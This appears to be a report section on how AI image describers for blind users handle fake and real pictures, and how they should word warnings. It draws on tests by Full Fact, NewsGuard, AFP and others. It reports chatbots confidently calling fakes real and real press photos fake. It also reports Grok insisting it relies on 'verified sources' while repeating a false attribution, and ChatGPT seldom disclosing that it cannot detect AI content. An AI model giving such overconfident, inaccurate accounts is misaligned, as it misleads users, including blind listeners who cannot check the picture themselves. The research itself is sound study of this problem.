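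The list can't be turned into an error rate because Full Fact did not report how many questions the chatbots answered correctly. One entry can also cover several chatbots making the same mistake, and a mistake repeated after publication counts as a new entry. Of the 18 entries in which a chatbot called a fake real, Grok appears in 15 and ChatGPT in five. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the trial, appears in one, for accepting a fake picture of Earth above a crater on the Moon. Its other mistakes were mostly about where videos were filmed.

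OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. The first point is fair for the two 2.5 models. Google's retest is weaker evidence, because the company ran it after Full Fact got in touch, when fact-checks of the claims were probably already online. Several chatbots in the trial corrected themselves by citing those fact-checks.

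OpenAI made a similar complaint about Full Fact's use of the API, a channel for developers that ChatGPT's ordinary users don't go through. This matters less for image describers, because an app such as Be My AI also sends pictures to OpenAI from outside ChatGPT. Full Fact's setup may therefore be closer to the app than ChatGPT's website is.

OpenAI's other, more serious objection was that Full Fact's questions had contained links to social media posts instead of the image and video files. A chatbot that can't open a link may be answering from the wording of the question and whatever it finds on the web, so some of the errors may show poor handling of links and not an inability to recognise a fake. Someone using an image describer gives it the picture itself instead of a link.

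Reporters at the news agency AFP found cases in which a company's AI assistant said that a picture from the company's own image generator was real. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) describes a picture that seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. People searching for him asked Google's AI Mode whether the picture was real, and it said yes. AFP traced the picture to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Google's image generator, Nano Banana. The picture had more than a million views.

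The second case was an image that supposedly showed protesters with flags and torches in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. AFP established that Gemini had generated it, but both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot identified it as a genuine picture of the protest.

These two cases show that such mistakes happened, but not how often. AFP did not name the model versions. Both cases predate the origin checks that Google added to Gemini and AI Mode. If the SynthID marks survived sharing, the same questions might now get the right answer. Copilot could still answer wrongly unless Microsoft gave it access to a decoder for Google's marks.

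A smaller test supports that explanation. In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, gave Gemini five still images from Nano Banana Pro after removing their watermarks. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports that Gemini identified all five as AI-generated. NewsGuard presumably removed only the visible watermarks and left the hidden one, SynthID, in place. Five images are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is consistent with Gemini being able to read the hidden watermark and no longer having to rely on how the image looks.

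### Videos when people ask outright

The main part of NewsGuard's test used videos, so its figures shouldn't be taken as rates for photographs. Analysts made 20 videos of false news claims with Sora, a video generator that OpenAI has since discontinued. Sora put a moving logo on each video, and the analysts used a free online tool to make copies without it. They gave both versions to three chatbots and asked "is this real" and, separately, "is this AI-generated", which made 40 questions per chatbot for each version.

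| Chatbot | Missed without the logo | Missed with the logo | Admitted it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

Chomnalez and Marchl did not give model versions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* guessed that the models were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a miss because it left the user unaware that the video was fake. That is reasonable for measuring detection, but a blind user is much safer hearing "I can't tell" than "The video does not appear to be AI-generated", ChatGPT's answer about one of the fakes. The test also included no genuine videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have scored perfectly.

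The logo made a very large difference. When a video had this watermark, the chatbots usually cited it as evidence and seemed to search more thoroughly for fact-checks. Grok sometimes misread the watermark, in one case attributing the video to "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

OpenAI told NewsGuard that "ChatGPT does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated". ChatGPT disclosed this limit in only 2.5% of the tests. A user who asked about a fake was far more likely to get a confident answer than a warning about this limit.

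OpenAI's statement may also no longer describe what its models can do, since GPT-5.6 Sol later identified most synthetic portraits in a controlled test. But the model missed most of the circulating fakes in another test, so OpenAI would still have good reason to warn users. Neither test used the ChatGPT app.

No published test of consumer chatbots on fake images appears to cover Astra, OpenAI's latest frontier model. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (late August 2026) is more recent than the Full Fact and NewsGuard image tests and found that chatbots did surprisingly well. But its 30 questions, written with NewsGuard, were about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. A chatbot can answer those by finding reliable reports, which may not exist for a new picture, such as one of a flooded hospital.

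## Wrong flags and the doubt they cast on real photos

Most of the image errors on Full Fact's list were fakes that a chatbot called real. A describer tuned to catch more fakes would usually flag more real photos too. When fakes are rare, the wrong flags can outnumber the right ones, as in the earlier example with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### How often a flag would be right

The numbers here are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a describer checks 10,000 pictures, of which 500 are synthetic and 9,500 are genuine.

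- **A detector** catches 90% of the fakes and has a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 450 fakes and 475 genuine photographs, so a flag is right 49% of the time. It misses 50 fakes.
- **A watermark check** can read the marks on 40% of the fakes, which is 200 pictures, and finds 199 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 10 genuine photographs. Its flags are right 95% of the time, but it misses 301 fakes.

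Odds give the same result. Before any check, the odds that a picture is fake are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by the share of fakes the tool flags divided by the share of genuine pictures it flags. For the detector, that is 90% divided by 5%, or 18, so the odds become 18 to 19. For the watermark check, the multiplier is about 400, so the odds become about 21 to 1.

The multiplier depends on the tool, and the starting odds on where the pictures come from. In the table, both tools stay the same and only the number of fakes changes.

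| Fakes among 10,000 pictures | Genuine pictures the detector flags | Detector flags that are right | Watermark flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 2% | 29% |
| 100 | 495 | 15% | 80% |
| 500 | 475 | 49% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 82% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 95% | Over 99% |

This detector's flags are right more often than wrong only if more than about 5.3% of the pictures it checks are fake. The share of fakes is probably well above that among pictures people ask about because the post seems suspicious, but it may be well below that when a describer checks every image in a feed.

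When blind people photograph their own post or medicine, almost none of the pictures are fake, so nearly every flag would be wrong. Someone who took 20 such photos a day would hear roughly one wrong flag a day. An app could avoid this by not running a detector on pictures from its own camera, unless the user asks about a picture on a screen or in print.

When a model is stricter about what it flags, more of its flags are right, but it misses more fakes. If 5% of 10,000 pictures were fake, then at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates on circulating images, about two thirds of its flags would be right, but it would miss 200 of the 500 fakes.

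These sums count a flag as correct whenever AI was involved. A photographer whose lightly retouched picture got Meta's "Made with AI" label would dispute that. In a reversal attack, someone adds an authentic AI mark to a genuine photo to discredit it.

### Press photos that chatbots called fake

The Tow Center's 2025 test of seven chatbots, including two versions of ChatGPT, also produced wrong flags. The researchers chose ten pictures by photojournalists from major agencies, all showing the kind of event that attracts misinformation. They asked the chatbots whether each picture was real and where, when and by whom it was taken. Only 14 of the 280 queries produced the right place, date and photographer. The newest ChatGPT model did best, but it got all three right only a little over a quarter of the time.

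Every chatbot called at least one of the genuine photographs AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did so for six of them. CJR reports that the chatbots often justified this by wrongly claiming that no news organisation had published the picture. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza, arguing that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in the press. Chatbots also sometimes called a downloaded photo AI-generated and a screenshot of it real, or the reverse.

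Wrong flags on six of ten photos do not amount to a false positive rate of 60%, because the chatbots averaged four queries per photo and so had several chances to get each one wrong. Ten dramatic news pictures are also a small and difficult sample. Newer models do much better. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of real photographs in the two tests described earlier.

GPT-5's reasoning would be worse for people who don't work for a press agency. A better search would have cleared the Reuters picture, because it has been published. But if a nurse photographs her own flooded ward and posts the picture an hour later, no search will find it in a newspaper.

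Chatbots also gave genuine pictures the wrong context. Most mistook Pope Leo in a photo for one of his predecessors, usually Francis, and so got the date wrong. Copilot said a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar was taken at a cathedral in Moscow. A describer that checked an accurate caption against either answer would have told the listener that the caption was false.

In a more recent case, from Full Fact's 2026 list, Gemini 3.1 Pro misidentified genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and it repeated the mistake after Full Fact published its article. The footage was circulating with a false caption, so a listener would have been right to distrust the post, even though the fire did happen.

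### Photographs of starving children in Gaza

In the summer of 2025, social media users asked Grok where two photographs came from, and its wrong answers led to public accusations against people who had used the pictures honestly (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025, *Grok, is that Gaza?*). Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, had taken both in Gaza.

The French newspaper *Libération* had published the first picture, which showed a starving child in July 2025. Grok answered that it had been taken in Yemen in 2016. Internet users accused the paper of manipulation.

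The second photo showed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in her mother's arms in Gaza City on 2 August. Her mother told AFP that Mariam had weighed 25 kilograms before the war and now weighed nine. Grok identified her as a seven-year-old Yemeni girl photographed in October 2018. The answer spread widely, and people accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the picture, of spreading disinformation.

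When users challenged Grok, it replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It eventually admitted the error, but again gave Yemen as the location when people asked the next day. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral that is partly trained on AFP's articles, made the same mistake about Mariam when AFP tried it. A blind person who checked one chatbot against the other would therefore have got the same wrong answer from both.

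These wrong flags were claims that a photo was out of context, which can be more persuasive than a vague suspicion of AI. Grok supplied a name, an age and a date, and false details like these sound researched.

### How a label affects belief in a real photo

Experiments show that people treat an AI label as a comment on the whole post. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half of the posts had genuine photographs, half had AI-generated pictures, and half of each set made a true claim. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI picture, and the last saw a third of the pictures wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled.

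Labels made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures. They also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with genuine, mostly unlabelled photographs. If a describer flags only AI images, listeners will hear no flag on an out-of-context photograph, such as version C of the flood picture (the old photo from another country), and could find it more convincing as a result.

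The experiment did not establish how much a wrong label harms a genuine photo. The effect was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant. Each person in the mislabelled group saw only two wrongly labelled photographs with a true claim, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

The evidence from text is clearer. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* describes University of Zurich experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Human-written headlines falsely labeled "AI-generated" lost as much credibility as headlines that AI had written.

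Many people doubt genuine photographs even without a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults a news article about protests in California and then asked whether its picture was AI-generated. Of those who saw the real agency photograph, 47.2% answered yes, almost the same share as the 45.8% who did so for an unlabelled AI copy of the scene. Adding the photographer's credit to the real photograph reduced its figure only to 42.9%.

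People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the publisher's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. The researchers did not assign that belief at random, so people who already distrusted the publisher may have been more likely to suspect its picture. The question also covered only one image and allowed only a yes or no answer. Still, the result suggests that a wrong flag would often confirm a doubt the listener already had.

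### The liar's dividend

Doubt about real pictures helps anyone embarrassed by them. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, called this advantage the liar's dividend. It grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because a person caught on a genuine recording can then more plausibly call it a fake. A describer's flags are part of that education, since even correct ones remind the listener that pictures can be misleading.

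In July 2026, a Fox News reporter asked Donald Trump about images from a bombed Iranian school that appeared to show fragments of US Tomahawk missiles. Trump replied that the images might be AI-generated. Novak (2026) writes in *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI* that there is no evidence they were. If a describer wrongly flagged one of those images as AI-generated, the flag would seem to a blind listener to be independent support for Trump's suggestion.

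A denial can be useful even if few people believe it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a case before the International Criminal Court in which a genuine video shows a commander giving an unlawful order. By claiming that someone cloned the voice, the commander could delay the trial or force a costly dispute between experts without convincing the judges.

### Experiments with false cries of "fake"

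The largest tests of the liar's dividend are five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, used real scandals over offensive or embarrassing remarks by four former politicians. Participants read about one scandal or watched it on video, and some then read an invented response from the politician. One version of the response stressed how much false information was circulating, and another blamed political opponents.

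Both responses worked against written reports. Averaged across four experiments, the first raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21, compared with silence. These are small to medium effects by the standards of political psychology. In the first experiment, 44% of readers opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% for one who called the report fake.

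The responses had no clear effect against video in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The wording may explain part of the difference between text and video. Politicians denied a written story but had to claim that someone had faked a video, which may be harder to believe.

Extra support did not always mean people disbelieved the scandal. In the last experiment, which asked most directly whether the politician had really made the remark, belief fell from 44% to about 35%. Earlier experiments with a vaguer question found no reliable drop. In one experiment, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim eliminated a small gain in support.

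A newer study found that politicians also benefited from calling real video fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. They rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7 after the deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

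The comparison with an apology probably makes the dividend look larger, because an apology admits the fault. People's belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the effect, though participants rated the genuine clips as more likely to be manipulated after reading the claim. The study took place in early 2024, and the protection video gave in 2021 may have weakened since.

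### Whether a blind listener is closer to the text or the video

None of these experiments tested blind people or still photographs, so applying their results to image descriptions is inference. Schiff and colleagues made their written reports by transcribing the videos, so readers got the same words as viewers but not the recording. Similarly, a blind person gets a photograph's content through a description without seeing the photograph. If text was easier to deny because readers had seen nothing for themselves, a description should be easier to deny than the photograph.

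A blind listener's situation doesn't exactly match the text condition, because the listener knows that a photograph exists and that other people can look at it. Some blind users also trust describers very highly, perhaps more than the readers in these experiments trusted a news report. A blind listener is probably between the two conditions, but closer to text.

The same reasoning may make a missed fake less damaging. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake scandal videos hurt an innocent politician's reputation and text-only fakes did not. If descriptions work like text, an unflagged fake would persuade a blind listener less than a sighted viewer, while a wrong flag would do more to discredit a real photo. That would be only a weak reason for describers to be more careful about wrong flags, because Dan's text-only fakes were not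 descriptions of images.

### Why a wrong flag is harder to overturn without sight

Suppose the hospital in the named town really did flood, and a nurse posted her own photograph of the corridor. A describer flags the photo as probably AI-generated because the water looks too smooth. A sighted person can look at the water and disagree.

A sighted person can also compare the photo with others from the same night. A few focus group participants in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* thought wrong labels were the less serious error for this reason. One said that other pictures of the same event would make a real photo "easier to authenticate". A blind person would need a describer to make that comparison, possibly the same one that wrongly flagged the photo.

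Asking again or trying a second app may repeat the mistake, as happened with the photo of Mariam. A watermark check can't prove the photo is real either.

The checks that can clear a real photo mostly involve text or people. For a press photograph, a blind user can look for the agency's page with the date and the photographer's name. For the nurse's picture, the user could look for a local news report, phone the hospital or ask a sighted friend to look at the water. A signed record from the camera would also be good evidence, if the nurse's phone made one and the file still has it.

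But once a describer has called a picture fake, the listener has little reason to check by reading more about the flood. The listener may hear about a missed fake later, when a fact-checker exposes it, but fact-checkers are less likely to write about a real photo that someone wrongly dismissed.

*The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that fake videos still influenced people who believed a warning that the videos were fake, so a correct flag prevents only part of the harm from a fake. Withdrawing a wrong flag might similarly leave some doubt about a real photo, although the study did not test that.

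### Weighing a wrong flag against a missed fake

How sure a describer should be before it flags a picture depends on whether a wrong flag or a missed fake would do more harm. Let *p* be the chance that the picture is fake, *M* the harm from missing a fake and *W* the harm from a wrong flag. A flag does more good than harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*).

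If missing a fake and wrongly flagging a real photo are equally bad, the describer should flag any picture that is more likely fake than real. That threshold drops to a 9% chance of being fake if a missed fake is ten times worse, and rises to 91% if a wrong flag is ten times worse. These figures assume the flag is a plain statement that listeners will believe. Softer wording could make a mistake less harmful.

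People disagree about which mistake is worse, and the answer probably depends on the picture. In the survey for *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 47.5% considered them equally bad, 33.6% thought an unlabelled AI image was worse and 17.4% thought a wrong label was worse.

With news photos, missing a fake and flagging a real photo can both be serious mistakes. A missed fake can damage an innocent person, and such fakes still get past popular tools. *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?* (Novak, 2026) reports that the detector ZeroGPT rated a fake photo of Trump kissing a woman on a golf course "93% real". A watermark check showed that the photo came from OpenAI's tools. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Grok repeatedly accepted an altered picture from a White House dinner as real, while ChatGPT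 and Gemini rejected it and Copilot said it did not have enough evidence.

A wrong flag on a news photo can lead someone to dismiss a real famine or bombing, and it can expose an honest publisher to accusations, as in the Gaza cases. Because this harm is similar to that of missing a fake, the describer should flag a picture only when it is more likely to be fake than real. The illustrative detector falls just short of that standard when one picture in 20 is fake, because only 49% of its flags are correct. Copilot's answer about the dinner was probably the right one for a describer without stronger evidence.

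**Scams.** When a stranger's picture comes with a request for money, missing a fake usually does more harm than wrongly flagging a real photo. The listener could lose money and probably won't get it back. After a wrong flag on the nurse's photo, a donor might wait a day and then give through the hospital's own website. A describer can therefore flag these pictures on weaker evidence, and the detector's 49% would be more than enough. But a family raising money after a real fire may have no official website to point to, and a wrong flag could permanently cost them donations.

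**Personal photos.** Fakes are rare among pictures from family and friends, so most detector flags would be wrong. If one picture in 1,000 is fake, only about 2% of the illustrative detector's flags are right. A wrong flag could also hurt. If a blind man's sister sends him the first photo of her baby and his describer labels it AI-generated, he has to doubt her or ask an awkward question. Failing to flag a playful filter would usually do no harm. For these pictures, a describer should probably leave out detector results unless the user asks for them.

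The sender's name isn't always enough to tell which of these cases applies. A photo of a grandson in a hospital bed looks like a family picture, but if it arrives from an unknown number with a request for money, the describer should treat it as a possible scam. To do that, it would need to read the message as well as the picture.

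## How a warning should be worded, placed and timed

A soft warning does less harm than a firm one when it is wrong, but it is easier to ignore. Developers have to decide how strong to make a warning, which words to use, whether to name the evidence, where in the description to put the warning, and whether users hear it without asking.

### Five wordings for the flood picture

Suppose a blind user shares version A of the flood picture, the fully synthetic one. The describer could respond in any of these ways:

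| Wording | What the user hears | Evidence the describer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | "Brown water floods a hospital corridor and reaches the mattresses of two empty beds." | None |
| Neutral wording | "An image showing brown water in a hospital corridor, level with the mattresses of two empty beds." | None |
| Reported signal | The description, plus "The file is marked as made with an AI tool." | A valid signed record of AI generation |
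| Graded doubt | The description, plus "This may be AI-generated. The letters on the ward sign don't form words." | A model or detector with a known error rate on similar pictures, and ideally a flaw that someone else can check |
| Verdict | "This picture is fake." | Proof of how someone made the picture, and of what the post claims it shows |

The first two need no evidence. Neutral wording adds three words and doesn't present the flood as a fact, so it would be a reasonable default. But it is a poor warning, because a describer that used it for every picture would give the listener no reason to doubt this one in particular.

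A report of a signal is still true if the listener draws the wrong conclusion from it, but its wording has to match the evidence. A SynthID watermark supports saying only that the image was "made or edited with AI". For version B, a detailed edit record might support saying "Someone added the water with an editing tool." For version C, the warning could give the date and place of an earlier copy.

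If warnings express degrees of doubt, the developer has to make sure that words like "may" and "probably" reflect how often the detector is right. If one picture in 20 is fake, the illustrative detector in the previous section is right in 49% of its flags, which justifies "may" but not "probably". The model shouldn't choose the word, since Hildebrandt reports research showing that AI systems cannot reliably distinguish knowledge from guesswork. The app could instead choose from a few fixed phrases, based on how often the detector's flags have been right.

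Calling a picture "fake" is a claim about deception as well as about how the picture was made. A signed record can prove that AI generated the picture of the flooded corridor, but not that anyone meant to deceive. If the describer can also read the post, a better warning would be "This is not a photograph of last night's flood," though that still leaves open whether the hospital flooded.

### How hedging changes blind people's trust

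The earliest experiment with blind people on how to word such warnings dealt with wrong captions rather than fake pictures. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues first watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with software-generated image captions, four of which were completely wrong. The researchers warned all six participants that some captions would be wrong.

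Participants mostly found ways to make the wrong captions fit. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote about proving wrong those who say our best days are behind us. The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption tentatively described a man doing a skateboard trick. One woman decided the tweet would make sense if the skateboarder was old. She had told the researchers she only half trusted captions and checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them, yet she said she would probably have retweeted this one. Another participant laughed off the uncertain wording of a caption about a tree, saying "okay, whatever."

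The researchers then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people, who each read ten tweets with captions. Some captions stressed confidence ("I'm really confident that's a cat" or "There's an 80% chance that's a cat"). Others stressed possible error ("There's a small chance I could be wrong" or "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). The table shows the average ratings.

| Rating | Stressed confidence | Stressed possible error |
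|---|---|---|
| Trust in captions that did not fit the tweet (out of 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Help from captions that did not fit (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Help from captions that fit (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Stressing that a caption might be wrong made people rely less on the captions that seemed out of place, all of which were at least partly wrong. Words and percentages worked about equally well. The effects were small, and the analysis appears to have treated one person's ratings of several tweets as if they came from different people, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

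The wording was also only as reliable as the software's confidence score. The software captioned an alligator on a golf course as a horse with 98% confidence, so in one version of the experiment, the phrase meant to encourage caution became "There's no way I'm wrong about this."

Hedging would probably help less with the flood picture. In the experiment, hedging lowered trust when a caption already seemed odd beside the tweet, but someone faking a flood picks a picture that suits the post, so its caption is unlikely to seem odd. A listener who hears "I could be wrong" before a description of a flooded corridor may also think the water might be something else, not that the whole scene might be synthetic. An authenticity warning has to make clear that the doubt is about the picture, not the description.

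### Showing people where descriptions disagree

Another way to encourage doubt is to let people hear where models disagree. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, three models each described nine difficult images three times. Fifteen blind and low-vision people then had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable. Depending on the image, they got one description, a list of all nine descriptions, or a merged description, such as "the chair is red, pink, or magenta", with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed.

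| Result | One description | List of nine | Merged, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims called unreliable, per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or speculative claims caught, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims wrongly doubted, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People were more sceptical with the merged version, mostly of claims that were wrong. They caught about five times as many bad claims as with a single description, but they also doubted correct claims 13 times, up from five. In one case, a participant distrusted a correct mention of Romania in the description of a map because only some models had included it. The gain would probably be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers had chosen hard images and asked people to look for problems.

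Hedged wording again had side effects. Of the 24 claims that people doubted after hearing one description, they doubted five because the wording was tentative. One participant trusted a chart description because it "sounded more factual" and didn't use words like "perhaps", although it contained some of the worst errors. If a describer hedges only some descriptions, listeners may think the others are more likely to be accurate.

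The participants' preferences can help with wording a warning, even though comparing descriptions won't expose a good fake. When asked how to show the support for each claim, five preferred to hear which models agreed, four preferred percentages, four wanted nothing extra and only two preferred phrases such as "moderately supported". Others found those phrases ambiguous or confusing. These preferences are modest evidence for naming the source of a doubt, for example "Google's watermark check found a mark", and for letting people choose how much of this detail they hear.

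ImageExplorer, a research tool from 2022, encouraged scepticism by letting blind people touch parts of a picture to hear each one described. Layered and spatial descriptions can reveal inconsistencies that a single caption would miss. They might also help with some fakes, because a person who touched the ward sign could hear that its letters were gibberish, but a fake without visible flaws would pass this check too.

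### What listeners infer from an AI label

Most research on the wording of AI labels involves sighted people. In the survey for *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, labels on AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe false claims that came with the pictures. One such claim was about a mob storming a hospital in Birmingham.

As the previous section described, the labels also reduced belief in true claims with AI-generated pictures. One such post, which was correctly labeled, was about Lady Gaga appearing in a television series. Participants partly treated information about how the picture was made as evidence about whether the claim was true.

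The same could happen if the hospital really flooded and someone illustrated the news with a synthetic picture. A describer could reduce the confusion by adding, "This doesn't show whether the hospital flooded." These studies didn't test that sentence, and it would be tedious after every flag, so it probably belongs in answers to follow-up questions or in flags on news posts.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* summarises an experiment by Epstein and colleagues in which people correctly connected "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that the content was intentionally misleading. A describer should therefore avoid the last two labels when the motive is unknown. For version B, "edited to add water" is also more informative than either.

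Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs. All of them made people believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but how much people trusted the label depended on its design. In a study of Twitter's misinformation labels, Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman found no overall effect on how people interacted with posts, although labels that gave context or a good explanation could reduce interaction. Both results suggest that a reason is worth including in the warning when the describer has one.

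Labelling some items can also make unlabelled ones seem more genuine. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect. When some false posts carry warnings, people may assume that a post without one has passed a fact-check. This could explain why the AI labels in the survey made false claims paired with genuine photographs more convincing.

Users could take a describer's silence as a sign that an image is genuine. Announcing "No AI mark found" whenever a check finds nothing would probably make this worse, because it sounds as if the image has passed a test. The app could instead explain its limits when the user first sets it up, and again when the user asks about a particular picture. A useful answer would be, "I can check for Google's watermark, but many AI pictures don't have one."

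A general reminder that pictures may be fake may also make people doubt real ones. In two studies of deepfake videos, warnings made viewers more suspicious of both real and fake videos, because the viewers could not reliably tell them apart. A blind person who hears only a description is likely to have the same difficulty with pictures.

### Why email warnings went unused

Email providers already warn blind people about suspicious emails. In *Assessing Suspicious Emails with Banner Warnings Among Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sharevski and Zeidieh (2024) studied how 21 people dealt with these warnings. Nineteen used Gmail and two used Outlook. During a 45-minute call, each person opened messages in their spam or junk folder, using their own account, device and screen reader or magnifier.

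To make sure people encountered a phishing warning, the researchers secretly arranged for Amazon to send each of them a harmless account-creation email that Gmail tends to mark as phishing. Fourteen of the Gmail users received it. The warning they were most likely to encounter was therefore mistaken, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

Most participants could get their screen reader to speak the banner, but many missed or ignored it until the researchers pointed it out. Some screen readers spoke the word "phishing" before the sender and subject. Participants didn't find this very helpful because they were listening for the sender and didn't expect the word there. Outlook's banner came after the subject line, and one user said it was easy to go past it.

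Listening speed made the problem worse. Many screen reader users listen to speech much faster than people normally talk, and one said that words such as "spam" and "phishing" got lost in the long text around them. Another participant described paying little attention to the warnings after the first one. This supports the idea that people tune out repeated warnings, but the study could not measure how quickly that happens.

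Even people who heard the banners often didn't know what to do about them. Gmail's warned of danger without making clear who might be stealing what, and one Outlook user couldn't tell who had identified the message as junk. A describer that said only "This image was flagged" would likewise not tell users who flagged it, what the danger was or what to do.

Participants suggested a short warning with an optional explanation, such as "Gmail marked this email as a phishing/spam; tab to see why". One wanted the explanation to include the clue, such as "arnazon" in place of "amazon" in a sender's address, so that people could recognise the trick next time. Others suggested playing brief tones, which users could change or turn off, before and after the warning. In an earlier laboratory study, people noticed a bell followed by a short spoken warning more often than Gmail's usual warning.

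An image describer could use the same structure, with a marker such as "AI-generated image" and the reason available on request. A tone could draw attention to the marker but shouldn't replace it, because a tone can't explain what is wrong and doesn't appear on a braille display.

### Length, order and user settings

Any flag adds time to an already long description. In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 11 blind people practised with Be My AI in a laboratory and then used it at home for ten days. In the home conversations, they typed or dictated a median of 10 words and got a median of 160 words back. This is very probably the University of Maryland study covered in *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026), which reports the same complaint about Be My AI's long answers.

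At 300 words a minute, an illustrative speed for a screen reader, those 160 words take 32 seconds. A ten-word warning adds two seconds, which hardly matters for one picture. But if the describer added the same warning to 100 pictures a day, the user would spend more than three minutes a day hearing it. The warning also wouldn't help the user judge whether a picture is fake, because in the odds calculation from the previous section, a warning that comes with every picture, real or fake, has a multiplier of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

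A listener has to hear at least the beginning of a familiar notice to know what to skip, so the informative words should come first. "AI-generated image" takes about half a second to hear, whereas a notice that begins "Please be aware that some images online may have been created using" has 12 words before it mentions AI.

Participants in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study often wanted an overview first, with the option to ask for more. A warning based on strong evidence should be part of that overview, because it changes how the listener should understand the rest of the description. If it comes at the end of a 160-word description, the user may stop the speech before reaching it. A weaker doubt about one detail, such as a sign or a hand, is probably clearer after the description, when the listener knows which detail it concerns. None of these studies compared the two positions for image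 warnings.

In 38 of the 363 home conversations, people asked nothing after the first description, and they were nearly always satisfied with it. They would have missed any warning that the describer saved for a follow-up answer, which is another reason to put warnings in the first description.

Some participants wanted a "hurry mode" that would give only the bare minimum. One man checking his clothes before going out would have been happy with "no stain, it's good to go." Developers who build this mode should still keep a short flag, at least for pictures from other people, because someone skimming posts in a hurry has less time to become suspicious and the flag adds only three words.

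An image describer could let users choose whether to hear only strong evidence or weaker doubts too, and whether to get a short marker or a full explanation. *ViDscribe* (Cheema, Elahimanesh and colleagues, 2026) found that blind and low-vision people considered customised video descriptions more effective and enjoyable than the default ones.

Many people will never change the default settings. Be My AI did not remember preferences between conversations, so study participants had to repeat them. One woman liked asking for less detail when the researchers showed her how, but she never did it at home. She said she just asked for information when she wanted it. The default therefore has to work for someone who has never thought about fake images.

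### Always, on request or when the stakes are high

The main advantage of an always-on flag is that it reaches people who suspect nothing. Whether they keep listening probably depends on how often the flag is right. At the rates in the previous section's illustration, with one fake in every 20 pictures, someone who heard 100 descriptions a day would hear about nine detector flags, half of them wrong. A watermark check would produce about two flags, nearly all of them right. Always-on flags are therefore much easier to justify for watermarks and signed records than for detectors.

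Giving flags only on request avoids the repetition and most of the wrong flags. But it doesn't help users who aren't already suspicious.

Asking a chatbot can also produce unreliable answers. One participant in the Be My AI study heard that a dog bed cost $699.90 and asked whether the price was really $69.99. The model corrected the price, but the researchers could not tell whether it had checked the picture again or merely repeated his suggestion. Someone who asks "Isn't this fake?" might likewise get a yes because the question suggests it. The app should answer such questions by running its watermark and image-search checks and reporting the results, so that the answer doesn't depend on the user's phrasing.

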